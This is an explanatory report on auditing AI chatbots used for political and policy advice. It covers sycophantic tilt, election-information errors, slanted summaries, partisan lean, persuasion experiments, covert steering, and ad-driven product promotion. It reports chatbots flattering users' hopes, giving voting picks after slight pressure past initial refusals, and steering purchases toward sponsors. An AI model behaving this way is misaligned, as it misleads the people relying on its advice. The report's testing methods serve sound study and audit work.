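A biased adviser can be better than none and still much worse than an unbiased one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how this happens. The AI in their model has more information than the user about some fact that affects the user's welfare. Its objective combines accuracy with the user's perceived welfare (how well off the user feels). Welcome news makes people feel better off, so this objective rewards biasing advice towards what the user would like to believe.

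In a simplified example with invented numbers, a minister hopes that the heat pump scheme is working and thinks the chances are even. If it is working, the chatbot always reports that. If it is failing, the chatbot reports the failure only half the time and otherwise reports that the scheme is working.

A naive minister who hears good news becomes certain that the scheme works. A sophisticated minister knows about the tilt, and so knows that the chatbot gives good news every time the scheme works and half the time it fails. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + 0.5), or two in three. That is the correct inference from the chatbot's answer, but a straight adviser would have told the minister for certain whether the scheme works. Knowing about the tilt protects the minister from false confidence but doesn't recover the missing information. Egorov and Sonin reach the same conclusion in their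 model, where the AI's messages respond less to the facts than they should.

Now suppose an opposition politician hopes the scheme is failing, and the chatbot tilts its answers the other way for that user. If both users are naive, they can ask about the same scheme on the same day and become certain of opposite conclusions. In the model, differences in what people want thus become differences in what they believe, which leads to polarisation and radicalisation.

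Egorov and Sonin find that the chatbot's distortion matters most when people's hopes and beliefs differ, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which people are misled most when they already believe what they want to be true. In the example, a minister who is already 90 per cent sure of success should be about 95 per cent sure after good news, so jumping to certainty overshoots by only five points. A minister who hopes for success but gives it a 20 per cent chance should rise to about 33 per cent, so jumping to certainty overshoots by 67 points. Naive users who suspect something unwelcome are therefore in the most danger, and such suspicions are a common reason to seek advice.

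In the model, better-informed people also get more informative and less tilted advice, so those who most need help get the worst advice. Greater sophistication helps people interpret the advice but can also make the advice itself worse, much as referees may add more praise to job references when employers discount it. Both results complicate the usual recommendation to be an informed and sceptical user.

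Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment partly fits this account. They think people on average expect some flattery and allow for it, and they found less convergence among participants who used AI less than once a week. But none of their participants talked to an untilted chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much more people would have learned from one.

Egorov and Sonin also suggest that a tester who cannot change the facts can measure the damage by varying the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. An auditor could ask about the scheme as someone who wants it to work and thinks it does, as someone who wants it to work but doubts it does, and as two opponents, one who thinks it works and one who doubts it. Their model assumes that pleasing the user is part of the AI's objective. This can happen without any provider intending it, because fine-tuning on human ratings can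 reward answers that people like to hear.

### Answers that are wrong whoever asks

To find plain errors, testers need questions with known correct answers, such as questions about voting rules. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes the most extensive recent test. The non-profit commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

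Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. When the researchers asked the same questions in Spanish, 32 per cent of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent in English.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the research used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. AlgorithmWatch also used developer interfaces, so its examples are open to the same objection. An office can avoid this problem by testing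 the product its staff use.

NPR's own test, which Bot Mutiny also describes, showed that a chatbot that first refuses a request may comply after slight pressure, so a test that stops at the first refusal can miss the failure. Reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including the remark that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None did so for the independent.

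Error rates also depend on the questions and on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An office learns more from testing a system on its own questions than from a published average, provided it checks enough answers. If 6 per cent of a system's answers are seriously misleading, someone who checks 20 has about a 29 per cent chance of finding none of the misleading ones. Checking 50 reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

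Errors of this kind are relatively easy to fix because somebody keeps an official list. In October 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

Policy work seldom comes with such a list. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) used the official memoranda that explain proposed laws in Romania as a partial substitute. They gave six models the details of 15 proposals and asked for the most likely official justification. They ran each model five times on each proposal, and an AI judge compared the 450 outputs with the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5.

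The three best models averaged about 4.6, and the other three between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did better on laws that follow a template. Proposals that implemented European Union directives or amended procedures averaged 4.5, while one that reserved funds for a particular religious institution got 3.9. For proposals like that one, the models tended to give reasons that sounded right but had no basis in the actual politics. Some otherwise competent legal analyses also contained invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a competence trap, because fluent, well-organised text discourages the reader from checking the details.

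The study is modest. The judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to give longer answers higher marks. The prompt told the models to guess at reasons, and an official memorandum may leave out why a politician wanted a law. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a greater danger to legislators than a fixed political lean, but they did not score the outputs for political lean, so their data cannot settle that. The results do support using such systems more freely for routine legal drafting than for explaining why a rival party has proposed something.

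### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose 40 organisations object to a planned law and 10 support it, and a summary accurately describes three objections and three endorsements. A minister who reads only the summary will think opinion is evenly divided.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured one form of this in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They used an AI model to label each original text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, then counted how often the two labels differed. The labels differed for 26.5 per cent of product reviews, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article from the researchers' university, UC San Diego. That figure counts a shift from neutral to positive the same as a complete reversal, and it includes any labelling mistakes.

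The researchers then gave 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so an average summary would have a smaller effect. They also tried 18 ways of reducing these distortions and other errors, and none worked for every model and situation. Most of the models were small, and the best-known, GPT-3.5-turbo, is long out of date, so current models may well do better. An office can check this by having the staff who take their own notes on a few of the originals record the tone as well.

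### Which faults fact-checking can find

Fact-checkers can catch a wrong deadline or an invented article number by comparing individual statements with a reliable source. This method can't catch an answer in which every statement is true but the selection, emphasis or conclusion is skewed. AlgorithmWatch calls such answers "accurate-but-skewed" and argues that government guidance concentrates too much on false statements and discrimination.

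| Fault | Can fact-checking find it? | A more suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voting deadline | Yes | The official page |
| Invented article number | Yes | The text of the law |
| Plausible but unfounded motive for a law | Only if someone recorded the real one | A person who took part in the negotiations |
| Missing alternative explanation | No | Asking what else could explain the figures |
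| True arguments chosen to suit the user | No | A paired test with opposite leanings |
| Summary more favourable than the documents | No | Reading a sample of the originals |

Fact-checking a skewed answer may make matters worse. An aide who confirms all eight statements in a memo will probably trust its conclusion more, although the memo omits eight others that would have supported the opposite conclusion. Thorough checking also takes much of the time the system was supposed to save, so it makes sense to check mainly the statements that would change the decision if they were false.

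The paired test also has a limitation, because it detects only answers that change. It would miss a chatbot that favoured one party's position no matter who asked.

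## Testing for political slant and its effect on users

A paired test would miss a steady slant. To measure one, testers have to compare the answers with something outside the system, such as the average position of a parliament, the judgement of ordinary readers or the parties on a ballot paper. One company's models can come out left-wing on one of these measures and right-wing on another.

### Questionnaires and real votes

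Most researchers have tested for political slant by giving models political questionnaires and plotting the answers on a left-right scale, and most have found that the models lean left. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament. All 66 models fell within a narrow area to the left of the parliament's average.

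Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to answer yes or no. On the questionnaire, eight of these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok 4.20 answered no to 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large to 40. Both rejected progressive proposals about as often as conservative ones, a pattern that a left-right scale cannot represent.

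Some of this difference may come from the format, because the questionnaire allowed degrees of agreement and the referendums did not. The models' training data may also have included some of the referendum results, which could explain why GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the Swiss electorate on 47 of the 48. Even so, a test that uses concrete proposals is probably a better guide to the advice ministries will get, because that is what they usually ask about.

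Questionnaire scores also depend on how the tester asks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes an experiment with the Political Compass Test using eight openly available models, 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all shifted the scores considerably. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that language affected scores on a German voting quiz, and that larger models leaned further left. Barmettler cites a later study in which size made no difference. Barmettler also cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2 per cent. If that holds more widely, questionnaires are better for ranking models than for locating any one of them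 on the political spectrum.

### Readers' ratings and one-sided answers

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study that measured slant as readers perceived it. Andrew Hall of Stanford University and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 paired comparisons of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased output, ranked second.

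When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less slanted and better. But Hall acknowledges that readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Habitually presenting both sides can also favour the status quo.

Newer tests measure how often a model argues only one side. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports one by the *Washington Post*. AInauten's summary of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, says that GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90 per cent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57 per cent of its answers and only the left-wing side in the other 43 per cent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-wing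 answers than any other model, but more of its answers were purely left-wing than purely right-wing. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, though Gemini usually included one.

A Swedish test of longer texts produced a milder result. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of just over 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 political issues. Five models usually stayed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. Because the political middle in Sweden differs from that in the United States, both tests could be accurate about the same model.

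Companies also run their own tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models scored 99 per cent on the company's own measure of even-handedness. The site could not find how many questions Anthropic had used or who had graded the answers. It ran 36 pairs of requests, each pair seeking the same help for opposing sides, and an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Even a perfect 36 would be compatible with uneven treatment in up to about 8 per cent of cases.

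### Advice on how to vote

Testers can also ask a model directly whom to vote for. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 three times about each of 479 US midterm races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent and Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent. The picks did not simply follow local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

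These percentages leave out refusals, which made up 22 per cent of GPT's answers and 26 per cent of Grok's. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, also describes a follow-up in which Convovo turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so the follow-up does not show which one mattered. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the original question.

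For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), researchers at Princeton University had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This shift is small, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and is closer to sycophancy than to a fixed slant. AI models scored the answers, which is a weakness because Hall found in 2025 that they could not accurately predict what readers would perceive as slanted.

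In countries with many parties, a model can favour one party over others that hold the same views. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models during Japan's 2026 lower house election. Each profile gave the voter's sex, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and most also stated an opinion on one issue. That opinion changed the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most seven.

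When the profile stated left-wing opinions, all five models favored the Japanese Communist Party, although two smaller parties were equally left-wing on the same issues. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern in March 2026. When the profile stated no opinion, three of the original five most often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, and the other two usually refused. A questionnaire that only placed the models on a left-right scale would have missed their preference for the Communist Party over other left-wing parties.

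| Method | What counts as neutral | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy questionnaire | The average of a parliament or the middle of a scale | Abstract answers may not match advice on real proposals |
| Readers' ratings | Readers notice no lean | Accurate answers can look slanted |
| Counting one-sided answers | Both sides appear | It can reward false balance on settled facts |
| Mirrored requests | Each side gets equally good help | It does not test which side the system takes when nobody specifies one |
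| Voting advice | Parties with the same views get the same chance | The answer depends on which issues the tester picks |

An office would do best to combine at least two of these tests. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that testing along a single axis is not enough.

### Where the slant comes from

Models that first learn from the same text can end up with a similar political slant. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many questions because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers. Fine-tuning seems to add to the slant. Barmettler cites research in which models began near the centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions, and other research in which training on human ratings moved the opinions they expressed towards those of liberal, higher-income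 groups.

Providers can also deliberately change a model's slant overnight. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite this as an example of why people worry about a company steering millions of users through a system prompt. Users noticed because the claims were so obviously unrelated to the conversations. A change that affected only the order of arguments would be much harder to spot.

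Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers most easily through the web pages it retrieves. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, point out that a model's training stops well before polling day, so current information about a race has to come from pages it finds. States and campaigns therefore have a reason to publish pages for chatbots to find, and to make those pages look like independent journalism.

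In the latest audit of such sources, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots for citations of partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The figures do not show that the cited sites changed the answers or that anyone created them with chatbots in mind. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it gains if people worry about this problem. But checking who owns the cited sites takes minutes and would expose much of the problem.

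The web pages available to AI systems can tilt their advice even if nobody has planted content for that purpose. In Japan, the Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to AI systems, while major newspapers block them, and Miyazaki and Hall think this explains why the models favoured the party. Party websites were the main type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because Grok relied mostly on national newspapers but showed the largest shifts towards the Communists.

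### What a slanted assistant does to decisions

A measured slant matters only if it changes what people think or do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers did not mention that the model might be biased.

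In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again. Conservatives usually support one topic (such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder) and liberals the other (such as building more multifamily housing). On the conservative topics, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who had used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who had used the neutral one. For Republicans, the odds of such a shift were less than half as high with the liberal chatbot as with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot made no clear difference to Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it.

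On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, with the odds of lower support about four times those in the neutral group. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. But the neutral chatbot had moved both parties in a liberal direction, so even a system that refuses to take sides on most quiz questions may shift its users' views.

The second task was closer to government work. Participants played a mayor dividing spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. These were the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot opposed their own party:

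| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

After a short conversation, each group would have moved about 8.4 million of a 100 million budget towards the other party's usual priorities. The conservative and liberal versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasised safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised a fairer society. Fact-checking would catch little of this difference in emphasis.

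About 54 per cent of the participants with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed somewhat less in a few comparisons. Both results are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew about AI. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which chatbots persuaded people less when they seemed politically biased. Fisher's experiment used an old model with a much heavier slant than ordinary products have, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. It does show that belonging to the other party gives people little protection against a chatbot's slant.

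Open partisanship may have advantages. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. Those with partisan assistants performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their own evaluations than those with neutral ones, especially when the assistant expressed views opposed to their own. Yet participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. The partisan assistants probably helped because open partisanship keeps people alert, while apparent neutrality makes them more willing to accept what they read.

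This contradicts Fisher and colleagues less than it seems to. An alert user can check information, but there is no correct way to divide a budget against which to check an adviser's suggestion. In the trials, people also judged the assistants' usefulness more accurately when they used two, one leaning to each side of their own political position. An official dividing a budget could reasonably try this.

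### Experiments with voters

In larger experiments, researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) reports four such experiments, covering elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences by more than political advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

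*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. AI models moved participants about 13 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with a British policy, compared with participants who chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them 8.3 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

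The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An office could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by asking for short answers, but it would lose information that may be useful.

AI can also change what people do. The same researchers found that AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 14,779 British adults, found that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions. The chatbot in the charity experiment described earlier had no detectable effect on donations, but it was not trying to persuade anyone.

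Chatbots that persuade with facts can do harm because their facts are not always reliable. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots gave both the most information and the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on two of the studies, does not think that lies are more convincing than the truth. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones. It can also make more errors for one side than the other, even when instructed to be truthful, which gives one candidate an unintended advantage.

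### Covert steering in ordinary use

All these experiments included a political conversation by design. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when one has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 registered voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it was relevant to the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

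Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so passing remarks seem to persuade far less than a conversation on the subject.

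Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason not to slant its chatbot covertly. A more aggressive version might persuade more people but would be easier to detect. But Velez and colleagues used only a system prompt, and further training could make a model more persuasive.

This is reassuring about voters, but less so about a minister who asks a chatbot about pension reform. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, which the minister's question provides immediately. Fisher and colleagues' budget task is a better model of the minister's situation, although its participants had nothing at stake.

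### From one conversation to an election

The effect on an election can be estimated as the share of voters who consult a system multiplied by the average shift among them. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults had used AI for election information. If 40 per cent of voters shifted by the 21 points of the open conversation, the total vote would change by 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 points, or by 1.7 points if 8 per cent did. Changes of that size would decide many elections, but the calculation assumes that all those voters have a long conversation with a chatbot arguing for the same side.

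The table starts from the higher figure and drops these assumptions one at a time. The fractions used, one half and one in ten, are invented for illustration.

| Added assumption | Change in the total vote, in points |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent of voters consult a chatbot and all shift fully | 8.4 |
| Only half of them use the slanted one | 4.2 |
| Half of those already agree with it | 2.1 |
| A third of the effect lasts until polling day | 0.7 |
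| Only one in ten has a long conversation on the subject | 0.07 |

Several other factors could reduce the figure. More people have firm views on presidential candidates than on universal basic income. The effects of chatbots that lean in opposite directions, as GPT and Grok did in Convovo's test, would partly cancel out. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

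The 1-point estimate for covert steering already includes people who never heard the argument. If a tenth of all voters regularly used the slanted chatbot and disagreed with it, the total would change by about 0.1 points, though the experiment is compatible with anything from a slight backfire to nearly 0.4 points. Even these small changes could matter in a very close race, because each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the sides by two votes.

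### Rules that require neutrality

Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the AI models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul reports that Democrats feared it would tilt AI to the right. There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A government that pays for advice can insist that the supplier keep its own politics out of it, and Hall's study suggests that a simple instruction reduces the slant that readers perceive.

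In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the US effort does not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. Without a stated measure, an agency could choose its test after seeing the results. Depending on the test, it could fail GPT-5.5 for giving one-sided answers, pass it because related models appeared moderate in a Swedish test, or reject Grok for leaning left or right. Suppliers who want the contract would then have good reason to guess which answers officials prefer.

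Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure to please the administration would undermine trust. Its researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had so far changed much in response to Washington politics. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing its questions, scoring method and pass mark before any supplier takes the test, and by letting people outside the government repeat it. The opposition could then at least see which definition of neutrality the government had chosen.

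## Testing for commercial influence

A system that treats every political party alike can still favour whoever pays for it. Commercial influence is in one way easier to test for than political slant, because testers can compare how a system treats a product when its maker pays and when its maker doesn't.

### How money can enter an answer

Suppose the energy minister's aide now asks a chatbot which manufacturers could supply heat pumps for a national scheme. A manufacturer might have bought a labelled advertisement that appears beside the answer. The operator might earn a commission from a manufacturer and use the system prompt to tell the model to favour that company in the answer. The provider might favour its own products, which would matter more if the aide were asking about software. It might also train the model to keep people talking, because longer conversations leave room for more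 advertisements.

| Route | What the user sees | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement | The advertisement and its label | Compare answers with advertising switched on and off |
| Sponsor favoured in the answer | Nothing, unless the system discloses it | Swap the sponsor's name between identical products |
| Provider's own products favoured | A recommendation like any other | Put the same question to rival providers' systems |
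| Training that rewards time spent | Perhaps an offer of more help after every reply | Count the exchanges needed to finish a standard task |

Most of the experiments concern sponsors. There is much less evidence on training models to increase the time users spend with them, and it is hard to interpret because a follow-up question may both prolong a conversation and be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that companies would gain little from more flattery, but they do not show whether any provider trains its models to hold people's attention in other ways.

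*Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents through the agents' tools. An agent could act on an advertisement that its user never sees.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to expose commercial influence. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), models instructed to work advertisements into their answers scored only about 2 per cent lower on some benchmarks.

### What OpenAI promises, and what has changed

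OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, with adults in the United States. OpenAI's announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), says that the advertisements don't change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also promised to label them, to keep them visually separate from the answer and to give advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. The advertisements would appear on the free and cheapest paid plans, but not on business, enterprise or education accounts. An aide whose ministry provides one of those accounts would see none, while an aide using a free personal account might.

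The business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and it covered 89 countries. OpenAI argues that the income pays for free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

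OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules in the meantime. In February, it said that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, it stopped blocking them by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), but OpenAI left the February statement in place. The rules still barred advertisements for legal services in August, but by 20 November OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allowed licensed professionals in the United States to place them.

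OpenAI still bans political advertisements and all advertisements from government bodies. It also keeps advertisements out of conversations about a user's serious health condition or financial hardship, and out of those involving political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning. But a neutral question about heat pump subsidies doesn't clearly count as any of these, and an advertisement for a heat pump is not political, so the aide with the free account could well see one.

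In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, users who click on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI could fully keep its promise about ChatGPT's own answers while these users talked to a sponsor's agent.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises much more easily than others.

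| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Advertisements carry a label and stand apart from the answer | Yes, by looking |
| They stay out of sensitive conversations | Partly, by posing as users with such problems |
| Advertisers receive only totals | Partly, by buying an advertisement and seeing what OpenAI reports back |
| They do not influence answers | Partly, by comparing answers |

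SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking, has made the largest outside count of advertisements in ChatGPT. It asked the chatbot 50,006 commercial questions in July 2026, and 25.9 per cent returned an advertisement. The share was 28.7 per cent for questions about health care and 28.8 per cent for those about news and politics. These figures do not show that OpenAI broke its rules. Search Engine Journal points out that many of the news and politics questions concerned newspaper subscriptions, and that the health questions were commercial queries, not conversations about someone's illness.

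For someone seeking advice, the most important promise is that advertisements do not influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system writes the reply and another picks the advertisement, so a failure in the advertising service does not delay the reply. If that is accurate, the advertisement beside an answer has little opportunity to change it. But a provider could still train the model in ways that suit its advertisers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also developing pilot checks with outside measurement companies, but these assess whether a conversation suits the advertiser's brand, not whether advertising influenced the answer.

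Outsiders could test the promise, because OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages. A tester could ask the same product questions on accounts with advertisements on and off, then count how often the answer recommends an advertised brand first. If that happens in about 30 per cent of answers, 400 questions in each group would measure the difference to within about 6 percentage points. Detecting a bias of 2 points would take about 5,000 questions in each group. This test would not detect a bias that affected every account equally, but the tester could look for one by tracking a brand's position in the answers before and after it starts advertising, alongside similar brands that never advertise.

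### How far a chatbot can steer a purchase

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments to measure what happens when the model itself promotes products. They registered their predictions and methods in advance. In total, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

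Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed the other three versions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
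|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people who ended up with a sponsored book by only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points, or about one person in three. The five models were about equally effective.

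Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. People's main difficulty was therefore realising that the chatbot was steering them.

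The persuasive models praised sponsored books and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one than about each of the other books. Warnings about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. The models chose their own tactics, so this does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. Still, an office could easily check a memo to a minister for these tactics by counting the words and caveats given to each option.

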